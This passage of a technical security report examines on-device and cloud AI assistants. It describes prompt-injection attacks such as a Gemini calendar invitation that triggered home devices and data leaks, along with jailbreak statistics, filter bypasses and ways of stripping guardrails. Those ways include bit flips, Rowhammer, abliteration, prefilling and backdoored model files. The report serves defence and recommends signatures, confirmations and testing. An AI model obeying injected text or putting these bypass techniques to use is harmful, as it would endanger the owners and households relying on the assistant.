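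The display trick would achieve little on the example speaker, which reads its answers aloud. But an attacker who can redirect the model does not need to evade the speaker's filters to unlock a door, because an unlock request contains nothing offensive or dangerous for them to block.

### Gemini and the calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. These assistants rely on cloud models. In most demonstrations, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, which required only the victim's email address. Depending on the victim's settings, the invitation appeared in the calendar automatically. When the victim later asked Gemini about the week's meetings, the title entered the conversation.

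Google had designed Gemini to limit what hostile text could do. Separate agents handle the calendar, email and home devices, and only a central model can start them. However, the calendar agent has to pass meeting titles to the central model. In the tests, a title contained injected instructions for that model to wait and act when the victim next gave an ordinary reply, such as a thank-you. Gemini then opened a window, switched on a boiler or turned on the lights. In other demonstrations, it deleted calendar events, started a video call that showed the victim, and sent meeting titles to an outside server by including them in a web address.

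The paper describes 14 scenarios but did not demonstrate all of them. For planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, it cites someone else's earlier demonstration. Its claim that a self-spreading email attack is possible is an inference from a successful attack that stole email subjects. The paper rates 73% of the threats as high to critical, but its list puts 10 of the 14 (71%) in that range. The ratings combine the authors' scores for damage and ease of attack. The study recorded videos of successful attacks but did not report how often the attacks succeeded, so there is no success rate to compare with RSAC's 76%.

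Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025. In a reply printed in the paper, Google said it had extended user confirmation to sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It said it had rerun the original attacks along with many variations and was satisfied with the results, but it gave no figures. Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although there is video of the attacks, and thanked the researchers for helping to "shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

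Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists two further layers: reminders around outside text that tell the model to stick to the user's task, and notices that tell users when a defence has blocked something. Google DeepMind (2025) also runs an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. In a later post, Google wrote that defending against indirect prompt injection requires continuing work rather than a one-time fix.

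Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of defences would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower. They assumed an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation. They did not test this assumption, and RSAC's success against a model with two filters is a reason to doubt it.

An attacker can practise against an on-device model on their own phone without the maker noticing, whereas the operator of a cloud model can look for repeated attempts in its logs.

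### Are small models easier to steer?

Most measurements of small models concern jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something harmful. They give some indication of how firmly a model follows its training, but a model that reliably refuses dangerous questions can still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 openly available models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Each test used 70 harmful questions and 12 attack methods, one of which was asking the question directly. Another model judged the answers. The attacks' average success rate was above 40% for 61% of the models, and 37% of them answered more than half of the questions when asked directly.

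The study found almost no relationship between a model's size and its average success rate. The correlation was +0.11 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is well within what chance could produce. Comparing individual models shows why a single figure for size is misleading:

| Model | Parameters | Harmful questions answered when asked directly | Average over 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 Chat | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 68.0% |
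| StableLM-2 Chat | 12 billion | 18.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| TinyLlama Chat 1.0 | 1.1 billion | 71.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| MiniCPM, trained on example answers | 2 billion | 18.6% | 41.7% |
| MiniCPM, with added preference training | 2 billion | 45.7% | 60.5% |

The larger StableLM model refused far more direct requests than the smaller one, but the two Qwen3 models performed almost identically. Some elaborate attacks worked better on larger models, probably because these attacks work only if the model can follow a complicated prompt. They often failed on the weakest models because those models lost track of the request. When jailbreaks did succeed on the weakest models, the responses were often repetitive and had little usable detail.

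Among models of the same size, training made a larger difference. In the MiniCPM pair, preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, more than doubled the success rate for direct requests. Wang and colleagues suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals. They also compared three 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or a related larger model. The average success rate was 28.9% for the ordinary version, but 6.7% and 1.6% for the two versions whose training examples included reasoning about safety.

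Compression has mixed effects. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) measured how often two Qwen3 models fulfilled unsafe requests before and after compression. AWQ is a compression method designed to preserve the most important weights more accurately.

| Version | Qwen3-4B: unsafe requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B: unsafe requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B: repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
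| Uncompressed | 14.7% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 59.8% | 3.8% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 60.2% | 7.6% |
| Plain 4-bit | 19.0% | 77.6% | 42.0% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the increase under plain 4-bit compression is 13 answers out of 300 and could be chance. The rate at which it helped with deception rose more clearly, from 42.7% to 53.7%. The smaller model appears to have stopped refusing, but it had also lost much of its ability to write. Its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%, and some of the answers counted as unsafe may have been nonsense.

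Wang and colleagues found that compression slightly reduced jailbreak success in the Qwen2.5 series, with AWQ performing best. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for another 4-bit method and found that pruning, which sets some weights to zero, severely damaged refusals. Results depend on the model and method, so a maker should test the exact compressed file it ships.

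All these figures also depend on who judges the answers and how many times the attacker tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into less common languages and got a success rate of 96.0% when they counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase. When a model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes were only translations of the request. In another test, they sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. The stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, although the model had refused all of them in a single round.

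There is little evidence that small models are easier to steer with prompt injection. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) used safety notices for pilots to attack seven open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Success rates were between 53% and 64%, with no trend by size. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) measured success rates of 47.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 42.5% for a compressed 14-billion-parameter one, but only 27.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

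Larger models are sometimes more vulnerable to prompt injection. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that this was usually true when models sorted search results. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks on agents succeeded 26.3% of the time with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a legitimate part of the job and also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack.

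Small models seem worse than closed models at recognising an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that small models identified injections in web pages 4.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for closed models. But recognising an injection did not always stop a model from following it.

Few of these injection tests include a model as small as the example speaker's, but CyCraft compared several of about that size. They blocked between 55.1% of injections (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters) and 70.4% (Apple's model). GPT-4.1-nano, a cloud model, blocked 69.5%, so the maker can't assume that sending every message to the cloud model would solve the problem.

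### Defences and their costs

RSAC got past Apple's filters because the filters did not inspect the text in the form the user would see. A maker can reduce this risk by converting text to a standard form before filtering it (normalisation) and by removing invisible or unnecessary control characters. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested this on web pages that contained hidden instructions. Normalisation reduced the success rate of instructions hidden with invisible characters from 23.2% to 7.8% and added about 5 milliseconds to a typical request. It had almost no effect on instructions hidden in other ways, such as in image descriptions. Removing hidden parts of the page reduced the success rate of most of those instructions to around 10% and added 31 milliseconds.

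With both measures and a rule requiring the model to cite the page for every sentence, the average attack success rate fell from 24.9% to 4.7%. On real web pages, attacks adapted to the defences succeeded 5.4% of the time. About half of the remaining successes came from visible instructions, which cleaning cannot remove. Cleaning also reduced the system's ability to answer questions by about 2 percentage points.

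The filter, the model and the screen should all receive the same cleaned text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the cleaned text with the original, because a large difference is a warning sign. Some unusual characters should be kept, because some emoji and some text that mixes Arabic and English need them.

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) tested a guard model, a small model that filters input, on three Android phones, where it took about 135 milliseconds per request. The guard model blocked more than 85% of harmful prompts and reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. On the paper's own test data, it misclassified between 1.6% and 2.9% of each type of prompt. At that rate, a household making 50 requests a day would have about one harmless request refused daily.

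Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a guard model with 1 billion parameters. It roughly halved the success of most attacks but reduced the success of one by only 2%. At 4 bits per weight, it would need another 0.5 GB on the example speaker, a third as much as the main model. A filter that flags improbable sequences of words stopped nearly all attacks with gibberish strings, so it might also have stopped RSAC's. It did nothing against attacks in natural language.

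Splitting words into unusual tokens reduced the success rate of most attacks to nearly 20%, but it also made models misread ordinary text. Further training on one type of attack lowered the average success rate against three weak models from 58% to 10%, but gave almost no protection against an attack that approaches its goal gradually over several messages.

Guard models for harmful topics would let an unlock command through, so the speaker needs a detector for injected instructions. Many small detectors can read only about 512 tokens at a time, while the main model reads the whole page. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a test in which attackers got past Meta's Prompt Guard 2 every time by spreading their instructions across a long text.

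Limiting the assistant's tools reduces the damage even when detection fails. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five cloud models on text containing instructions in invisible characters. Without tools, the models followed the instructions at most 17% of the time. When they could run code to decode the text, one of Anthropic's Sonnet models followed the instructions 47.4% of the time.

On the example speaker, ordinary software should disable the unlock function as soon as the model has read a web page or message. It should restore the function only after the conversation has ended and the outside text is gone from the model's input. A shorter restriction would not stop the delayed instructions in the Gemini study. This causes some inconvenience, because an owner who asks for the news and then wants to open the door has to start a new conversation.

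Asking the owner to confirm an assistant's actions offers protection if the owner pays attention. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attacker who floods the user with approval requests. The attack always succeeded when requests were unlimited, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when they were limited. Fewer requests make it easier to take each one seriously. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting its programming agent work freely inside a restricted area cut approval requests by 84%.

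A speaker can turn on a light without asking but should always ask before unlocking a door. Ordinary software should ask in fixed words, because an attacker who manipulates the model could change the wording. A spoken "yes" or "thanks" is too easy to obtain, so the owner should have to say a PIN or tap a button on their phone. The software should keep the PIN out of the text it passes to the model.

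### How many trials the example speaker needs

Suppose an assessor sends the speaker 100 hostile messages and the model never produces an unlock command. The true success rate could still be about 3%. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%

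The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. It needs to be lower when an attacker can reach more people. The figures in the last column are based on an attacker sending one message to each of 100,000 speakers, with only the model protecting the door.

| True rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a success | Doors opened at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
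| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 |

An attacker can also send many messages to one household. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 messages works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

At 10 seconds each, 2,995 trials take a little over eight hours, so a maker can run them overnight for every software version. The trials should cover both the on-device and the cloud model. They should also vary the owner's request, the hostile text and its position on the page, because repeating one message would only measure the risk from that message. The assessor should use the settings the product ships with, including any randomness in the model's answers, and count the unlock commands the model issues rather than judge the wording of its answers.

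The calculation covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Someone may later invent an attack that succeeds more often, as the gap between CyCraft's and RSAC's results suggests. The assessor should therefore also test the lock as if an attacker already controlled the model, by sending an unlock command to the speaker's software in place of the model's answer and checking that the door stays locked until the owner confirms. The assessor should repeat this for each way a command can reach the lock, including the cloud model, scheduled routines and the phone app. Any failure in these tests is a bug that the maker can find and fix, however persuasive the attacker's text may be.

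## Protecting guardrails from someone who controls the device

Someone with root access to a device can change the model and its filters directly, while a stranger who can only send text has to find words that get past the model's training and filters. Owners who modify their own speaker know it has been changed, but a family that buys a modified speaker from a reseller may not notice, because it looks and sounds normal.

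### What each change removes

| What the attacker changes | What stops working | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| A filter's word list | Blocking of the deleted terms | Other filters, trained refusals |
| The program that calls the filters | All filtering | Trained refusals |
| The system prompt | The maker's instructions on tone, topics and tools | Filters, most trained refusals |
| The weights | Trained refusals | Filters |
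| The whole model | Everything the maker trained | Filters, if the program still calls them |

Filters are the easiest layer to remove, and Apple lets app developers turn them off in some cases. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee recommends a setting that does this for tasks such as summarising news. In the same post, the employee warns that the model may still refuse, because the setting doesn't affect refusals trained into its weights.

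System prompts are ordinary text. Willison (2024) commented on the ones Apple had left in readable form on the Mac, which included instructions not to hallucinate. One of them was an image safety filter, which Willison expected people to trick easily. Someone who can also write to these files can change the filter's instructions directly.

Further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a framework for developers to train adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust Apple's on-device model to a task. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which harmless training of this kind damaged a model's safeguards. A developer who adds an adapter should therefore repeat the safety tests.

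### Apple's decrypted safety files

In 2025 a developer known as BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of safety files that Apple uses with its generative models, containing lists of terms and rules for handling them. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, trebligdivad, found many entries about death in one file, alongside rules that enforce the correct capitalisation of Apple's brands. Other commenters mentioned racial terms, politicians and words such as "immigrant". One reader noticed that "unalive", a common online substitute for words about killing and suicide, seemed to be missing.

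Encryption could only delay this. A device has to decrypt a filter list to use it, as it does with a model's weights.

Someone who reads such a list can see which spellings it misses without trying them one by one. The files did not contain the language model's weights, and they did not let anyone change a list on another person's phone. An attacker would still have needed a way to get text to a victim's assistant. RSAC got past Apple's filters by storing the forbidden sentence backwards, which works against a word list even if the attacker has not read it.

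Apple made two known changes to its guardrails over the following months, but presented neither as a response to the publication. One corrected overblocking. A developer reported on Apple's forum that the model in the third test version of the software would not name the capital of France, although it answered for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The fourth version answered all of these questions. The other change was the protection against RSAC's attack in March 2026.

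A list that anyone may eventually read can still catch careless wording, but a maker should test it against people who have read it. Apple also uses models as filters. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) reports that Macs with Apple's own chips load 28 additional cryptexes, which are sealed system disk images, when their owners turn on AI features. One has a name that identifies it as a safety guardrail for generating code. Sealing a guardrail to protect it from changes is much more important than encrypting it to keep people from reading it.

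Read access to a model's weights is more useful to an attacker than a word list. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Liu and Li (2024) converted models from Android apps into a form that lets an attacker calculate which small change to an input will mislead the model. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks using lookalike models, and the changes to the inputs were a hundred times smaller.

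### How small a change is enough

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) looks for the fewest bits that someone would have to change in a language model to make it answer harmful requests. In ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, changing 5 to 25 bits produced success rates of 80% to 98% and barely reduced the models' general abilities.

So few bits can matter because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and one changed bit in the exponent can make the weight enormous:

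−1.75 × 2⁻⁴ = −0.109

−1.75 × 2¹² = −7,168

Finding the right bits took days of computing per model at first, but bits found in one model also worked in others with the same architecture and original training. A maker that fine-tunes a public model therefore can't rely on secrecy to protect its version.

The example speaker's on-device model has 12 billion bits, so changing 25 alters only one in 480 million. Checking the file's size or sampling parts of it would almost certainly miss the change, but a hash of the whole file would catch it. The success rates may not carry over to this model because 4-bit weights have no exponent, although their scaling factors often do.

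Other researchers have changed bits for different purposes. *SBFA* (2025) made language models answer two benchmarks almost at random by changing one bit, and its method also works on models compressed to integers. Owners would soon notice that failure, but they would have more trouble noticing the attack in *TFL* (2026), which changes the answers to chosen prompts and largely preserves the rest.

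Coalson and colleagues also carried out a complete attack without write access to the model. They used Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The attack worked against five models, with success rates of 69% to 91%. The attacker and victim shared a server graphics card that had error correction switched off. A person with root access to a speaker can edit the weights directly, without Rowhammer.

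*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a consumer product. The researchers studied the small special-purpose models in Apple's operating systems, which sort text messages or choose suggestions, but not the language model. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, they overwrote 16 bytes of a model that decides how to present suggestions, which changed its prediction for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. Changing 64 bytes of another model reversed every prediction they tested.

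Agyemang and colleagues found no check of the weights when the models loaded. The only barrier they found was the seal on the system volume, which the device verifies as it starts. Their jailbreak let them suspend the seal until the next restart, when the original predictions returned. An attacker who controls the start-up sequence could make the change last across restarts. The researchers called the models directly and did not observe a wrong suggestion reaching a user.

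Backdoors are harder to detect because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Huang and colleagues describe several for mobile models. DeepPayload adds a branch to the model that detects the trigger. BARWM leaves the model's structure unchanged and hides a different, imperceptible trigger in each image. TYPHON calculates new values for selected weights without training, which can plant a backdoor or make the model less accurate. All of this work concerns models inside apps, mostly for recognising images. An attacker still has to get the altered app or model onto someone else's device.

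Compression can also activate a backdoor. In one attack covered by the survey, a model passes inspection at full precision and misbehaves only after the developer compresses its weights to 8 bits. Tests on the uncompressed model would miss both this backdoor and the accidental loss of refusals that Agnihotri and colleagues measured.

| Change | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes of a suggestion model | Apple's iOS on a jailbroken virtual iPhone | 7 of 8 predictions changed |
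| 5–25 bits of a language model | Ten open models in a laboratory | 80–98% attack success |
| Bits changed by Rowhammer | Five open models on a shared server card | 69–91% attack success |
| One bit of a language model | Benchmarks in a laboratory | Nearly random answers |

Nobody in these studies altered the language model on a consumer device in its owner's home, but the iPhone result makes such an attack plausible on any device where someone has root access and no program checks the weights.

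### Checking the model when it loads

A maker can sign the model file and have the device verify the signature before using it. MMGuard, a tool that Huang and colleagues describe, builds a hash check into Android apps and stops a tampered model from running. It added an average of 449 milliseconds to model loading time and worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. The check is part of the app, so someone who can modify the app can remove the check.

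On a speaker, software that secure boot has already verified can check the model file's signature when loading it. This helps even if the chip has a boot ROM flaw. If a reseller has only a tethered jailbreak, the altered software disappears when the power goes off, but an altered model file stays in storage, and a speaker that never checks the file will load it at the next start. A signature check prevents this because the buyer's first normal start restores the maker's software, which rejects the file.

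The device also has to run the same copy it checked. If a program verifies the file and then reads it from storage again, someone can swap the file between the two reads. Apple's largest on-device model keeps reading weights from flash while it is in use, so checking them only at start-up would not be enough. Checking each block as the device reads it, as dm-verity does for Android's system files, covers both cases.

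An attacker with root access can change the weights in memory after the model loads, and none of these checks detects this. The change lasts only until the model loads again.

### Filters inside a trusted execution environment

An attacker with root access can't switch off a filter that runs in the TEE. But if the main model stays in ordinary memory, the attacker can bypass the filter by sending requests directly to the model. The model must therefore be in the TEE as well, and all its answers must pass through the filter. For the example speaker, that means reserving 2 GB for the model and a small guard model together.

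The arrangement protects people who use that particular speaker. If anyone extracts the weights from another unit, they can run the model on a laptop without the filter. A boot ROM flaw weakens the protection on the speaker too.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Some researchers try to build resistance to tampering into a model's weights, so that its refusals survive even when an attacker can edit those weights. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) repeatedly simulates an attacker's training and adjusts the model so that it would still refuse afterwards. SEAM instead adjusts the weights so that training on harmful answers damages the model's general abilities.

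Both assume that the attacker will train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two methods that need no training. Abliteration removes from the weights an internal signal associated with refusing. Prefilling puts the first words of a cooperative answer in the model's mouth, so to speak, and lets it continue. Abliteration was much the stronger of the two on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

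| Defence and benchmark | No attack | One altered version, chosen in advance | Any of 96 altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

The figures show the share of harmful requests that the model answered. The last column counts a request if at least one of 96 versions answered it, which fits the case of an owner with time to experiment. A reseller who bugs a speaker has to pick one version to install, so the middle column is a better guide to that case. The paper gives two different results for TAR in the last two rows, and the lower HarmBench figure can't be right if a single version reached 40% on the same requests. TAR clearly held up better than SEAM, but *Deep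 Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparison, partly because earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and less capable.

Hossain and colleagues ran a broader test with 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the best settings for each, counting only attacks that kept the model's score on a knowledge test within 10% of the original. Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most effective attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model helps with harmful requests. Developers of such defences have often reported that they resist thousands of training steps, but according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences lasted only several hundred when other people attacked them.

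### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to share dangerous information still has it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned that information. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the main collection. The strictest filter removed all of these, while another used a classifier to return harmless ones to the last part of the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

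The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about the removed subjects, but about as well on everything else. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this training substantially after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as defences added after training lasted.

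That takes more effort than defeating earlier defences, but a determined attacker could still do it fairly easily. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost around $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is getting suitable training text, because the datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

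The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model and supplied the passage. An assistant that searches the web routinely retrieves such passages, although a person could find them using the same search engine without the assistant.

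Filtering training data works for facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it does much less to prevent insults or a willingness to help with anything, because these need no rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. Apple (2025) excludes profanity and unsafe material from its training data. This may improve the model's ordinary behaviour, but there is little reason to expect it to stop someone from retraining the model to be abusive.

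In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the central result. A model's weights can be rescaled in pairs, one number growing as another shrinks, so that every answer stays the same. Further training then moves the weights at a different speed. They applied this to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and trained them for 293 steps on a biology test:

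| Model | Score on questions used in training | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance was an artefact of how the weights were scaled. Their first column supports this, but a model can raise that score by memorising the answers. On new questions, which are a better measure of knowledge, rescaling closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. With three runs per model and a spread of up to 5 points, the remaining 6 points could be chance or a real effect of filtering. The paper also proves that a model can contain no information about a subject at release and still learn it in one step. A maker therefore can't infer from the filtering alone how long a model will resist.

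*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering by pushing the model away from the unwanted subject throughout its original training. The paper tested this with medical knowledge as a stand-in for the unwanted subject. With this method, a model with 1 billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much training text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. The result is promising, but the model was a third the size of the example speaker's, and the method needs to be tested against the kind of attack that Rosati and colleagues used before anyone relies on it.

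### Open-weight models and the people who didn't choose

An owner who wants a model without guardrails can download an open-weight model instead of breaking into a speaker. These models are free, many have far more than 3 billion parameters, and Hossain and colleagues show that their refusals can be reliably removed. If the speaker uses Gemma 4, the owner can download the same model. On this view, spending money to stop owners from altering a small on-device model does almost nothing to protect the public.

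The argument is convincing as long as the device's model has no dangerous capabilities that open models lack. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones, and a model small enough to run on a speaker is well behind both. A maker with an unusually capable on-device model would have to reconsider the argument.

But the argument applies only to people who know that the guardrails are gone. A child doesn't choose the model in the kitchen speaker. Someone who buys a used speaker, or whose partner has secretly altered a shared one, assumes that it works as the maker intended. Free models elsewhere don't protect these people. The sexually explicit commands that Azdoufal got from the Eiliko robot suggest what an altered assistant could say to a child.

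A maker can let owners modify the model and still protect these users, who only need an alteration to fail or become obvious. Erasing the credentials and giving a permanent warning would work for a modified model as it does for other modified software. A speaker can give the warning aloud every time it starts.

### What to do on the example speaker

The maker should sign the weights, filters, word lists, system prompt and any adapters as one package with one version number. Separate signatures would let an attacker combine a new model with an old, weaker filter. Verified software should check the package whenever the device loads it. Training the model with TAR or SEAM would not be worth the effort here, since neither would stop a skilled owner and the signature already stops a reseller who has only a tethered jailbreak.

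The signature doesn't help if the reseller can also exploit a boot ROM flaw to install altered software permanently. Software that skips the signature check will still report that the model is genuine. The maker then depends on the cloud service to detect the change through attestation, which the same flaw makes less reliable.

Altered software can also skip the PIN check for the front door, or record the PIN when the owner says it aloud. If an attacker might control the speaker, the lock itself should reject any command that the owner hasn't approved on their phone.

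An assessor should extend the secure boot tests to this package. The speaker should reject the package if a single bit in any file has changed or if the version is out of date. On a development unit with root access, the assessor should also change a weight in memory while the model is running. The speaker probably won't detect the change, so the assessor should confirm that a restart removes it.

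## Sending requests from the device to a private cloud

With a private cloud, the phone verifies the server before sending it any data, whereas in the earlier checks the cloud service verified the speaker. The user needs this protection because encryption covers a message on its way to the server, but the server must decrypt it before the model can process it. From then on, the user of an ordinary cloud service has little more than the provider's promise not to look at the message.

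Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the most thoroughly documented attempt to replace that promise with something a phone can check.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

When someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email, the phone first decides whether its own model can do the job. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered this part of iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5. They found that a background program makes the decision without telling the user, and that no setting restricts Apple's AI features to local models. In their tests on macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the Mac, while summaries, lists, tables and suggested email replies went to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). They also warn that PCC receives all of a user's emails once the AI features are on, but their results list Mail's automatic previews as local.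 The results are more specific, so they are more likely to be right. However, they predate Siri AI, and Apple may since have changed which tasks run locally.

The phone then has to show that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. It identifies itself once to a separate Apple service and receives a long-lived token, which it exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs both kinds blindly, meaning that it signs a token without seeing it. Small numbers are enough to show how this works with RSA, a standard signature method. Let Apple's public key be 33 and 3, and its private key 7. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. The phone wants a signature on the token 5 and picks 2 as a secret blinding number:

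Phone sends: 5 × 2³ = 40, remainder 7

Apple signs: 7⁷ = 823,543, remainder 28

Phone removes the blinding: 28 ÷ 2 = 14

Anyone can check the signature: 14³ = 2,744, remainder 5

Apple has seen 7 and 28. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, Apple can confirm that the signature is its own, but it cannot match the pair to the earlier exchange, because a different token with a different blinding number could also have produced 7. Real keys have hundreds of digits, unlike the small numbers in this example.

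The phone's IP address could still identify the user, so the phone sends the request through a relay run by another company. That company can see the address but cannot read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address. This keeps the two separate as long as the companies don't combine their records.

Next, the phone needs a server it can trust. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, offers the phone a small set of servers that are likely to be free. Each server sends an attestation containing a public key and fingerprints of its software. The phone looks for those fingerprints in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove them without detection. The phone encrypts the request's key to a server only if that server's fingerprints match the log. The load balancer never has a key that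 can decrypt the request.

The log prevents Apple from secretly routing one user's requests to a server with special software, since the phone would reject software missing from the log. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a program after logging it, so phones may trust a release before any outsider has been able to inspect it.

A gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request on. The server decrypts it, checks the long-lived token, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and then deletes the request. Apple designed the servers to limit the damage if deletion fails. Each server encrypts its storage with keys that it replaces at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable. It also regularly discards the areas of memory that have held user data.

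Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has read. Deletion depends on the server's software, so the user has to rely on attestation and on someone having read that software closely.

### The failures behind Apple's five requirements

Apple derived its design from ways in which ordinary cloud services expose data, often through staff doing their normal work.

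| Requirement | Failure it should prevent | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A new version of the service starts logging prompts by accident | Deletion after each answer, no general-purpose logging |
| Enforceable guarantees | A load balancer that can decrypt traffic records thousands of requests during troubleshooting | Only approved servers have the keys |
| No privileged runtime access | An administrator copies user data while backing up a failing server, or a criminal steals that administrator's password | No remote shell or debugging tools |
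| Non-targetability | An attacker controls one server and steers a chosen person's requests to it | Anonymous tokens, the relay, and a limited set of servers for each request |
| Verifiable transparency | The company promises not to keep data, and nobody can check | The public log and published software |

Non-targetability limits what an attacker gains by breaking into a server, but it doesn't prevent the break-in. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 servers, an attacker controls one of them, and any of 20 servers could open a given request. The attacker's server could then open 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%, of all requests. Someone who sends 50 requests a day would have about three of their 1,500 monthly requests exposed. The attacker would collect a few requests from almost everyone but could not target a particular journalist or spouse. The requests would arrive without a name, unless the user had written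 one in the text.

### What outside researchers found

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. The program unpacked downloaded files without checking where they would end up. An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full system rights and redirect the server's telemetry, the measurements it reports about its work, to another machine. Two checks could have stopped this, but in Apple's published source code one was an empty function and the other, a hash of each download, was optional.

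In *CVE-2026-20685*, MITRE's official record of the flaw, Apple states that the attacker needed a privileged position on the network and might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw and awarded the researcher $150,000.

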